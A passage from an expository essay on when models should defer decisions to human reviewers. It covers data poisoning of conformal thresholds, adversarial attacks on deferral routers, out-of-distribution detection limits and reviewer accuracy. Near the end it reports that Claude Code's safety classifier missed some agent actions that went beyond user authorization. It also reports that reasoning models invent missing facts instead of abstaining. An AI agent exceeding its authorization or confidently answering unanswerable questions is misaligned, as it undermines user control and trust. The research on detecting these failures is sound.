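But the paper's theorems don't fully support its title. Einbinder and colleagues also proved that for any kind of label noise, there is a way of scoring answers for which the noise lowers the hit rate. In one simulation, they changed labels of the rarest class to the most common one, and the hit rate fell below 90%. They note that this could happen in medicine, where annotators may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) likewise shows that without assumptions about the noise, the hit rate can rise or fall.

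*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to use a known amount of label noise to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given. The method assumes that all examples with the same true label are equally likely to be mislabeled. Someone who chooses which claims to mislabel violates that assumption.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, measured the effect of well-chosen false labels in small tuning sets of 100 to 150 examples. One false label reduced the hit rate from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two reduced it to 85.9%. Their defense assumes that at most k labels are false, considers every way of changing up to k labels, and uses the most cautious threshold that results. One of those ways restores the true labels, so the threshold is at least as cautious as the one the true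 labels would give, and the guarantee holds again. The defense raised the hit rate with two false labels to 90.1%. The average set grew slightly on clean data, from 1.41 to 1.62 answers. But someone has to choose k, and the guarantee fails if more than k labels are false.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, limit the influence of each label by splitting the tuning data. In one test they divided 1,000 images into 22 parts and computed a threshold from each. Each threshold produced its own set of answers, and an answer entered the final set only if enough of the 22 sets contained it. For a 90% hit rate, their formula requires 18. A false label affects only one part, so four false labels cannot remove an answer that all 22 sets contain, and even 17 cannot add an answer that none of them contains.

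Their measurements follow the same pattern. With up to 4 false or altered tuning examples, more than 93% of the final sets were certain to keep all their answers. With up to 15, more than 87% were certain not to gain any. The weaker guarantee, against losing answers, matters more for a router because losing the right answer can lead the model to act on a wrong one, while gaining an extra answer usually just causes an unnecessary review.

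False data in the model's own training set are harder to defend against. Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 models on separate parts of the training data and combined their predictions by voting. With 4 altered training examples, only about 34% of the prediction sets were guaranteed to keep all their answers.

### Thresholds that adjust to feedback

Some systems adjust their threshold after every answer. If the target is to miss the right answer 10% of the time, the system becomes more cautious by 0.9 of a step after each reported miss and less cautious by 0.1 of a step after each reported hit, so one miss balances nine hits. This keeps the miss rate near the target even when the inputs change, as long as the reports are true.

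If someone hides half of the misses, the system settles at a true miss rate of 20%, because the reported half makes up the 10% it aims for. If 5% of all reports are wrong at random, the true miss rate settles at about 5.6%, because hits far outnumber misses and so more hits are reported as misses than the reverse. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) proves a general limit on the damage. The main new term in that limit is the number of hits reported as misses minus the number of misses reported as hits, divided by the total number of reports. False reports therefore do the most harm when they all go in one direction.

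One of their defenses ignores reports that cannot be true. If the threshold is so low that the set contains every possible answer, a reported miss must be false. In their tests with random errors, the standard method became far too cautious, and this defense restored the target. It cannot identify a false report when the threshold is in its normal range.

### Inputs altered to change the router's decision

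*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that people can manipulate a model's confidence to hide errors or deny service. Confidence can also mislead without an attacker, as it did when JEV judged wrong answers written in a more elaborate style. The photograph rule still sends every photograph to a reviewer, whatever its content, but it does not protect against altered web forms.

One defense is to choose the threshold using altered examples. Qian and Xing (2025) found in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that conformal prediction tuned this way could keep its hit rate near the target across a range of alteration strengths. An insurer would have to guess that range in advance.

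A trained router can also send an altered input to the wrong decision-maker, even if the model and the reviewers would answer it exactly as before. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a specialist who earns a fee for every case and has a partner who steers cases to them. The paper's method, SARD, trains the router to make the same choice for an input and for all slightly altered versions of it.

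They proved a guarantee for this kind of training. Take the loss under the worst alterations of a fixed maximum size, and compare it with the lowest such loss that any model and router could achieve. The difference is at most

ε₀ + C × ε₁,

where ε₀ is how far the model's own loss is from its minimum, ε₁ is how far the router's training loss is from its minimum, and C is a constant. Good training therefore leads to nearly the best possible routing under attack. This simple form requires the model and router to be flexible enough to fit any pattern. The theorem also assumes that alterations affect only the router, and it does not promise that the best possible loss is low or that the router will handle any particular input correctly.

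Montreuil and colleagues tested SARD on CIFAR-100 images with simulated experts, one of whom was weak. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Router | Unaltered images | Altered to cause any wrong routing | Altered to reach the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

SARD lowers the score by 5.8 points when nobody attacks. Judging by the first two columns, it would give a net benefit only if people altered more than about 15% of the images. The loss on unaltered data was much smaller in the other two tests. There was no measurable loss on house prices, and the object detection score fell only from 44.4 to 43.9. Under attack, SARD raised the object detection score from 9.7 to 39.0.

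### People who adapt to the policy

Some claimants will exaggerate if they know what the insurer rewards, though most would never attack a neural network. Strategic classification models this as a game in which the decision-maker announces a policy and people then decide whether to misrepresent themselves. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds the option for the decision-maker to abstain.

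In the worked example, each applicant has a true score between −2 and 2, with all values equally likely, and deserves acceptance if the score is above zero. Acceptance gives the applicant a utility of 1. Displaying a false score reduces utility by γ times the square of its distance from the true score, so no applicant will shift their score by more than K = 1/√γ.

If the decision-maker accepts everyone who displays at least zero, all applicants between −K and 0 pretend to have a score of zero. For K up to 2, the decision-maker wrongly accepts K/4 of all applicants. If it instead abstains on every displayed score between −K and K, an applicant must display K to be accepted, which is too far for any unqualified applicant to exaggerate. The decision-maker then makes no errors and abstains only on applicants between −K and 0, for an expected loss of c × K/4, where c is the loss from each abstention.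 With K = 1 and c = 0.2, the expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Qualified applicants between 0 and K are worse off, because they now have to exaggerate too.

Alkarmi and colleagues proved that the best abstention policy never increases the decision-maker's loss. This follows almost immediately, since the decision-maker can choose never to abstain. They also proved that if the classifier accepts the more likely candidates, expecting manipulation is never a reason simply to abstain on fewer cases.

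Whether abstention deters applicants from pretending to be qualified depends on how hard it is to pretend. At K = 3 and c = 0.2, the best policy reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.3. Fewer unqualified applicants pretend, but those who do have to go further, so the average amount of misrepresentation rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Above K = 4, pretending is so easy that abstention no longer reduces the loss. A false source label that takes no effort to write is an extreme case of this, and signed labels help because they are harder to falsify.

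Abstention in this model also leaves the applicant with nothing, whereas a claimant whose claim is sent to a reviewer may still get paid. The insurer's policy would therefore deter exaggeration less than the model predicts, unless reviewers usually notice the exaggeration.

Keeping the policy secret can lead the decision-maker to make more mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who cannot see the current policy and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In some cases, secrecy multiplied the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − d), where d is the weight people give to each older policy relative to the next newer one, so d = 0.9 can mean ten times as many mistakes. In others, the factor is the largest number of different true profiles that people can disguise as the same one.

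People who know that no disguise will work have no reason to use one, so openness lets the decision-maker see their true features and learn from its mistakes. These are worst-case results for policies without randomness, so secrecy may do less harm in an ordinary office. The insurer could hardly keep its photograph rule secret for long anyway, because claimants would notice that photographed claims take two days longer.

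## Inputs of a kind never seen before

An insurer's audits cover only the kinds of claims that existed when it ran them, and it will eventually receive new kinds. Sometimes the metadata shows the change. If the insurer opens a chat service, for example, claims start to arrive as transcripts, and a provenance rule can catch them because their source label is new. In other cases only the content is new. Customers might use the usual web form to claim for damage by delivery drones, when the model was trained before anyone had made such a claim. A provenance rule would miss these claims because they have the same label as 7,000 others that day.

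### A source on no list

Suppose 500 chat transcripts arrive each day and the model is wrong on 200 of them. Daily claims rise to 10,500 and the model's errors to 840. The wording of the photograph rule determines who decides the transcripts. "Send photographs to a reviewer" lists bad sources, so the model decides everything else, including the transcripts. The transcripts go to a reviewer if the rule is instead "Let the model decide web forms and scans", because it lists approved sources and they aren't among them. Both wordings have the same effect on the three original sources, so an insurer might not notice which one it chose until a fourth appears.

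A confidence threshold does not depend on a list of known sources. If the model's scores behave on transcripts as they do on photographs, a fifth of the 500 transcripts, or 100, would fall below the threshold and go to reviewers. The model would be wrong on half of these, so review would catch 50 errors.

| Policy | Transcripts reviewed | All reviews | Errors caught | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
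| List of bad sources | 0 | 1,000 | 300 of 840 | 5.7% |
| List of approved sources | 500 | 1,500 | 500 of 840 | 3.8% |
| Confidence threshold | 100 | 1,100 | 320 of 840 | 5.5% |

The approved list sends 1,500 claims to review, but the insurer can review only 1,000. If reviewers check 1,000 of those claims at random, they catch about 333 errors and selective risk is 5.3%, only slightly lower than with the list of bad sources. An approved list works best when the office has spare reviewers or can let claims from a new source wait.

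A trained router that uses the source as an input also has a default for unknown sources, though its designer may never have chosen it. The error predictor described earlier adds a constant to the log-odds of an error for each source, but it has no constant for transcripts. A common way to code such a model is to give one source, the baseline, a constant of zero and to treat any unknown source the same way. If the baseline is web forms, the insurer's most reliable source, the router treats transcripts as if they came from web forms.

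Computer security has a long-standing principle for this choice, which is that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, traces it to Saltzer and Schroeder, who included "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles in 1975. They reasoned that people make mistakes when they write permissions. Someone who is wrongly blocked will complain and somebody will fix the mistake, but nobody may ever notice a mistake that lets in someone who should be kept out.

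Deferral works in much the same way. If an insurer reviews every claim whose source is not on an approved list, forgetting to list web forms will add 7,000 claims to the review queue by evening. But if it reviews only claims from a list of bad sources and forgets to include transcripts, it will see nothing unusual, because the transcripts never reach reviewers.

Massacci objects that refusing access is safe only in some systems. Someone who is refused a file is no worse off, but refusing someone control of a machine can be dangerous. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut off a building's heating controllers from the internet. The controllers kept restarting to try to reconnect, and the heating went off. People had to restore it by hand after a freezing week. Massacci's other example is the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which pilots could not override software that relied on faulty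 sensors.

Deferring a transcript delays the insurer's payment by perhaps two days, which is usually acceptable but would be less so for a request to approve emergency surgery. In a system that has to act within seconds, handing an unfamiliar input to a person is a safe default only if someone is there and ready to act.

### Earning a place on the approved list

Inputs from a new source shouldn't go to reviewers forever, since the model may already answer many of them correctly. While the default applies, reviewers see every input from the source, so the insurer can record the model's answer to each one and compare it with the reviewer's.

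If n randomly chosen inputs contain no errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound r on the source's error rate simplifies to

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 150 checks without an error, the insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2%, which is roughly the measured rate for web forms. If the insurer accepts a rate of 10%, the rate for scans, 29 checks without an error are enough.

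Transcripts would fail quickly, because with an error rate of 40%, the first ten contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. But good sources would often fail too. A source with a true error rate of 1% gets through 150 checks without an error only 22% of the time. The insurer could instead allow one error in 236 checks, which supports the same 2% limit, but the same source would still pass only about 32% of the time. To pass reliably with so few checks, a source needs an error rate far below the limit.

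The insurer has to fix the number of checks in advance. If it instead restarts the count after each error and releases the source after any 150 clean checks in a row, a source with a 3% error rate would be released after about 3,200 claims on average, which is less than a week at 500 a day.

The 150 inputs should also be a random sample from a long enough period, since transcripts from one quiet week may include no storm damage. A released source should stay in the regular audit because its claims can still change.

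### A new topic on the usual form

Suppose 200 of the daily web forms are about drone damage and the model is wrong on 80 of them. The list of bad sources and the approved list both leave all 200 to the model. A daily audit of 50 random claims would include about one drone claim, and every two or three days it would include one that the model got wrong. The auditor would have to notice that these scattered errors all involve drones.

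The insurer can make some new content show up in the metadata by asking for more on the form. If claimants have to pick a cause of damage from a list that includes "other", drone claims will tend to fall under "other", and the insurer can leave that value off its approved list. This works only for the kinds of novelty that the form asks about, so a familiar cause of damage to an unfamiliar kind of property would still get past the rule.

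For everything else, the router has to rely on the content. The simplest signal is a drop in the model's confidence on claims unlike those it has seen. Confidence did drop in Kamath and colleagues' tests, but not by enough, and there is a mathematical reason why it can fail to drop at all.

### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

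If all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing number t, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing. For example, if the logit for "pay" is 0.3t and the logit for "refuse" is 0.1t, the gap at t = 10 is 2 and the model's confidence is 88%. At t = 50 the gap is 10 and the model's confidence is 99.995%, though the input is further from anything in the training data.

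Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, as long as no two labels have exactly the same slopes in any region. They find an exception hard to imagine in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because after dividing the logits by 2, the network still reaches the same confidence, only twice as far out. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, since these inputs are well above it.

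The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit. For example, an insurer's model might have learned from claims of up to $40,000 and then receive one for $4 million. A written rule that defers any amount outside the range of the training data would easily catch that claim. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. It doesn't cover drone claims either, since they use ordinary words and amounts and may not be far from the training data in this sense. The theorem shows that models don't automatically have low confidence on strange inputs, but it doesn't predict how confident a model will be about a particular new topic.

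Hein and colleagues proved that an RBF network, which bases its answer on the distance to stored examples, gives all labels nearly equal probabilities far from those examples. For ordinary image classifiers, they added noise images to the training data and penalized the network for being confident about them. The network was still highly confident about some images close to the noise. A stronger version of the method searches around each noise image for the variation with the highest confidence and penalizes the network's confidence on that variation. This made networks less confident about noise and unrelated images, with similar accuracy on the original task.

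They also thought it seemed impossible to prevent the problem in a ReLU network without changing its architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) makes such a change by adding an extra class to the output. Far from the training data, that class provably outweighs all the original ones, so a router could defer any input for which the extra class has the highest probability.

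### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to build a separate detector that flags unfamiliar inputs regardless of the model's confidence. The detector learns only from familiar inputs, since by definition nobody has examples of the unfamiliar ones. It can mistakenly flag a familiar input or miss an unfamiliar one.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a detector of unfamiliar inputs can come with a guarantee. They call detection learnable if an algorithm gets ever closer to the best available detection rule as it sees more familiar examples. It must do so at a guaranteed speed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, whatever share of new inputs is unfamiliar.

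Their first impossibility theorem allows any combination at all. Detection is then not learnable, except in the trivial case where the algorithm has only one detection rule to choose from. The trouble comes from overlap. Suppose a tenth of ordinary claims describe an object falling on a roof, all drone claims do too, and nothing else in the text distinguishes them. Flagging every such claim wrongly flags 10% of the ordinary ones, while flagging none misses every drone claim. If both mistakes cost the same and a share α of all claims involve drones, flagging is better when

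α > 0.1 × (1 − α),

which means when α is above about 9%. The training data contain no drone claims, so no amount of training data can tell the detector which side of 9% it is on.

The second theorem assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Detection can still be unlearnable, under three assumptions about the detection rules the algorithm can choose from:

- For every possible input, at least one rule would flag it.
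- There are rules that accept infinitely many inputs.
- The rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way.

The last assumption is surprising because a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible. It isn't enough here because a finite set of examples always leaves gaps, and the examples are consistent with those gaps containing either familiar or unfamiliar claims. Common neural networks generally meet these assumptions. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital files technically meet this condition, but the number of possible files is so large that this is little help to an insurer.

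A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar limits for detectors judged by AUROC. An insurer therefore can't avoid the problem by ranking claims from most to least familiar and choosing the threshold later.

These theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work everywhere, but many detectors do reasonably well on standard tests. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can work in some narrower settings, such as when the new images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that different situations need different detectors.

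Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for assumptions that would make detection possible. They first strengthened the negative result by showing that detection can be impossible if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. This holds even with unrestricted detection rules and even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case.

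If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, however, the detector can accept inputs within τ of a training example and flag all others. It then never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, the insurer can calculate in advance how many examples it needs. Garov and Chaudhuri found similar results when the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs are spread smoothly rather than concentrated at isolated points.

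They suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and standard tests have convenient properties like these. A chat transcript is probably far from a web form by most measures of distance, but a drone claim may differ from a claim about a fallen branch by a single word. The insurer also can't know τ for topics that don't exist yet.

### Abstaining with the new inputs in hand

The detectors in these theorems have to be ready before any unfamiliar input arrives. But an office that decides claims in the evening already has the whole day's claims on file, though not the right answers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that such unlabeled inputs are enough to limit a model's errors no matter how the inputs have changed, even if an adversary chose them.

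The Rejectron algorithm starts by training a classifier on past labeled inputs. It then looks for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on all the past inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. Where the two disagree, the past data don't determine which is right, so Rejectron defers those inputs. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs and stops when no such classifier disagrees with the first on more than a share ε of the new inputs.

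Suppose a very simple model pays every claim below a cut-off. The insurer has paid all past claims up to $3,000 and refused all those above $5,000, with none in between, and training has set the cut-off at $4,500. Of today's 10,000 claims, 200 are for about $4,000. The model would pay them, but a cut-off of $3,500 fits the past claims equally well and would mean refusing all 200. Because they make up 2% of the total and ε is 1%, Rejectron sends them to reviewers. If there had been only 50 such claims, it could have left them to the model, which would have made at most 50 errors on them.

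The proof assumes that the correct rule is a classifier of the type being searched. This rule agrees with the model on all past inputs, since the model fits those perfectly. If the model were wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs that it still answers, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would have found a disagreement and could not have stopped. The search takes at most 1/ε rounds because each round defers more than a share ε of the new inputs.

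Deferring everything would also prevent errors, so Goldwasser and colleagues limit unnecessary deferrals as well. With n labeled past inputs and n unlabeled new ones, let

ε* = √(8d × ln(2n) / n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n,

where d is the VC dimension and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. If Rejectron uses ε* as its stopping point, the model answers wrongly on at most a share 2ε* of future inputs like the new ones, and Rejectron would defer at most a share ε* of inputs like the past ones. The error limit is a share of all inputs, including deferred ones, so selective risk can be higher.

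### The price of the guarantee

For a linear classifier with nine features, d is 10. With δ at 0.05 and 100,000 past claims, the formula limits errors to about 20%, which is useless to an insurer whose model is wrong only 6.4% of the time. With a million past claims and as many new ones, the limit falls to about 7%. Halving the limit takes roughly four times the data, compared with about twice the data in ordinary learning, where the inputs don't change. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid needing this extra data in general. Such formulas are usually pessimistic, and real error rates may be much lower.

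The algorithm may defer a larger share of new inputs to reviewers than it did of past inputs. The increase is at most the statistical distance between past and new inputs, which is the smallest share of past inputs that one would have to replace to make them look like the new ones. If 2% of claims are suddenly about drones and the rest are unchanged, the deferral rate rises by at most 2 percentage points. If all the claims are of a new kind, the algorithm may defer every one.

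Two of the assumptions are also demanding. The first is that the right answer for any given input never changes, so the guarantee no longer applies if the insurer stops covering drone damage. The second is that some classifier of the chosen type is perfect. If the best one is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and unnecessary deferrals below the order of √η. If the best classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, the combined rate could therefore be around 10%.

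In exchange, the method handles a case that defeats any router looking at one input at a time. Someone who finds a single wrong answer above the confidence threshold can submit the same claim a thousand times. Each copy looks normal, but together they form a cluster in which a second classifier can disagree with the model. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and mixed capitals into the test set. A label-free version of their method deferred mostly capitals and kept accuracy high on the rest. In another test, an adversary repeated images that the classifier got wrong, and the method deferred mostly those.

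They also warn against using it when the training data leave out a group of people. If a company trained a face classifier mostly on light-skinned faces, abstaining on dark-skinned faces could itself cause harm, and collecting better data would be preferable.

Rejectron may also take too long to run, because it needs a program that can find the classifier with the fewest errors on any labeled dataset, and for many types of classifier nobody knows a fast way to do that. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaced this program with one that only has to handle labeling errors in one direction, and proved that no weaker requirement would be enough. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first algorithm for linear classifiers whose running time stays manageable as the number of features grows. The algorithm allows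 any change in the new inputs but requires the training inputs to follow a bell curve in every direction.

Other researchers let the learner reject the whole batch when it detects a significant change. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) made this efficient for some simple classes of neural networks that predict numbers. An insurer could use such a test as an alarm, but on the day that 2% of its claims were about drones, it might have to send all 10,000 to reviewers. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that the two options are equivalent in theory. Both are still difficult when no classifier fits the labels perfectly. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for that case and shows that meeting it is at least as hard as ordinary learning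 from such labels, which is already intractable for many classifiers.

The idea also extends to systems that take a series of actions. In *Learning When to Stop*, the system follows one policy learned from an expert's demonstrations, compares it at each step with a few others that fit the same demonstrations, and stops at the first disagreement. Setup requires recordings of what the expert encountered in the new environment, but not of what the expert did there. A car trained on dry roads could thus use dashcam footage of snowy roads to learn when to pull over.

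### Language models and unanswerable questions

A language model can defer by writing that it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 20 models did so when they should, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some were about events after the model's training or things nobody knows. Others rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion, or left out something essential, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog.

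The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, including by expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem. It ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions without known answers to nearly zero on one medical dataset. Average abstention barely changed with model size across the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models didn't reliably abstain more, and on questions whose answers had changed since training, the models that were more accurate on the answerable ones tended to abstain less.

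Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the versions they were built from and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average. The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, the subjects this training emphasizes. The models often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer usually improved accuracy but reduced abstention further. One likely cause is a training stage that rewards answers a program can check, which lowered abstention in a family of models published at several stages of training.

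A carefully written instruction to abstain when appropriate helped. The measurements are somewhat rough, because another language model classified which responses were abstentions, and its labels matched human judgments 88% of the time. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are much older than those in use in late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

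*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal signals often indicate that a problem has no solution, even when the models go on to answer it. If so, a probe trained on those signals might identify questions to defer that the model's written answer would not reveal. A reviewer who receives such a question may need information that the question leaves out. If a web form omits the date of the damage, for example, the reviewer can't decide the claim from the form any better than the model can, but can call the claimant and ask.

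## What the human reviewer adds and what review costs

Most calculations so far assumed that reviewers correct every error they see. In experiments, people missed most errors or did little better than guessing, and they did worst on the cases the machine also got wrong.

### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic switched most subscribers to "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this classifier with people who approve commands by hand.

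A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
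|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The most important figure for routing is the testers' stop rate on commands the classifier had missed, which was only 5%, compared with 15% on those it had blocked. If a person had checked everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

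Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain the drop, but part of it could come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, and testers who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

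Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify the new default. The setting also favored the classifier, because testers had none of their own code to lose and little reason to fear a command in a test environment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result means little without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when the feature was new, reports a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It also reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

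Evidence from ordinary use is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those commands are probably harmless. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. People may pay more attention to a plan than to one in a long series of commands, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

### Photographs from the Serengeti

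The testers saw mostly harmless commands. A confidence threshold instead sends people the cases where the model's confidence is low. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied such cases using pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model judged whether each picture contained an animal, and it deferred the roughly 1% of pictures whose scores fell within a band where it was unreliable. After brief training, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 deferred pictures. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right on half of them.

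Without seeing the model's answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Guessing would have scored 50%. On a broader set of pictures, individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time. They were different people, but the gap is so large that an office should not estimate its reviewers' accuracy from ordinary cases.

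The model was right on 57.7% of all the pictures that the system deferred. At the participants' rates, reviewing 100 such pictures would correct about 21 of the model's 42 errors but would also turn about 19 of its 58 right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of two correct answers.

The experiment also varied what participants were told. With no message, they were right 58.4% of the time. Telling them only that the model had deferred the picture raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked harder. Seeing the model's answer without that warning reduced their accuracy to 41.9% on the pictures it had got wrong. Wrong answers from the model lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, while right answers raised it by only 5.1. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already agreed with most of the model's right answers, so seeing those answers changed few minds.

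They don't expect these exact effects to appear in other tasks, and the radiologists in Sun and colleagues' test did slightly better with the AI's answer than without it. Still, an insurer could cheaply try telling reviewers when the model has deferred a claim and showing them the model's answer only after they have decided.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Suppose reviewers correct a share a of the model's errors and spoil a share b of its right answers. If the claims they see contain E errors and R right answers, review removes

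a × E − b × R

errors.

A confidence threshold selects claims that are often hard for people too, such as a smudged digit that nobody can read. The photograph rule selects some of these, but the model was confident on 800 of the rule's 1,000 claims. If glare misleads the model but not people, reviewers might correct 90% of the model's confident errors and only 60% of its low-confidence ones. If they also change 2% of right answers to wrong ones, the photograph rule removes about 226 errors a day and the confidence threshold about 147. With perfect reviewers, the difference was only 30. But if glare also misleads people, so that they correct only 40% of the confident errors, the photograph rule removes about 126, fewer than the threshold. Neither experiment shows which case is more common, because neither tested people on confident errors from a poor source.

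Hard cases also take longer to review. Bondi and colleagues estimate 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult picture and 1 second for an easy one. They calculate that the model would reduce a month's reviewing from 302 hours to about 3, but they get 302 hours by allowing 10 seconds for every picture. At 1 second for each easy picture, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, so the saving is closer to tenfold than a hundredfold.

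Suppose the insurer's reviewers take six minutes to review a low-confidence claim and three to review any other. Reviewing the claims selected by the photograph rule would then take 60 hours a day, and reviewing those selected by the confidence threshold would take 100. In 60 hours, reviewers could check only 600 low-confidence claims, and if they picked them at random, they would see 162 errors instead of 270.

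Another problem with provenance rules is that they can give reviewers long runs of correct cases. When 30% of photographs are wrong, a reviewer almost never sees 20 right answers in a row. If phones improved and only 3% were wrong, any 20 consecutive claims would be error-free more than half the time. If reviewers then caught errors at the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would find about four errors per 1,000 claims. At $20 a review, catching each error would cost about $4,900 and prevent a loss of $400.

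Even at the current error rate, the rule is worthwhile at these costs only if reviewers catch more than one in six of the errors on photographs. This threshold ignores any correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones.

The insurer can measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding claims with known errors to the queue, following the design of Anthropic's study. About 250 planted claims would measure a catch rate of 80% to within 5 points. The insurer would have to remove the planted claims before paying them and vary them enough that reviewers couldn't recognize them.

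### Surges and daily quotas

Under the photograph rule, a storm that doubled the number of photographs to 2,000 a day for five days would leave 5,000 claims waiting. Reviewers working enough overtime to handle 200 extra claims a day would need 25 working days to clear them. The insurer could avoid the delay by lowering a confidence threshold instead, but the model would then decide more doubtful claims.

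British visitor visas are an example of such a queue. A program sorts applications into "complex" ones, which only senior officials may decide, and "non-complex" ones, which junior officials may grant. The program routes work between people rather than between a model and a person, but queues fill in the same way. When travel resumed after the pandemic, demand exceeded the forecast by as much as 700% in some markets, and the service struggled to meet its processing targets through most of 2021 and 2022, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations*, an official inspector's report (Neal, 2023). The non-complex queue recovered first. Of the applications received worldwide on November 1, 2022, officials decided 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones.

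Senior officials had a target of 25 decisions a day and junior ones 40 to 50. Clerks who entered the applications had targets of 50 in one office and 70 in another, and one clerk told inspectors that they were "just looking for trigger words". Decision-makers then had to fix the clerks' mistakes. Managers were supposed to check 10% of both complex and non-complex decisions, but they did fewer checks when many new staff arrived. A surge in work can therefore weaken supervision just as inexperienced people join to deal with it.

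### Scrutiny by nationality

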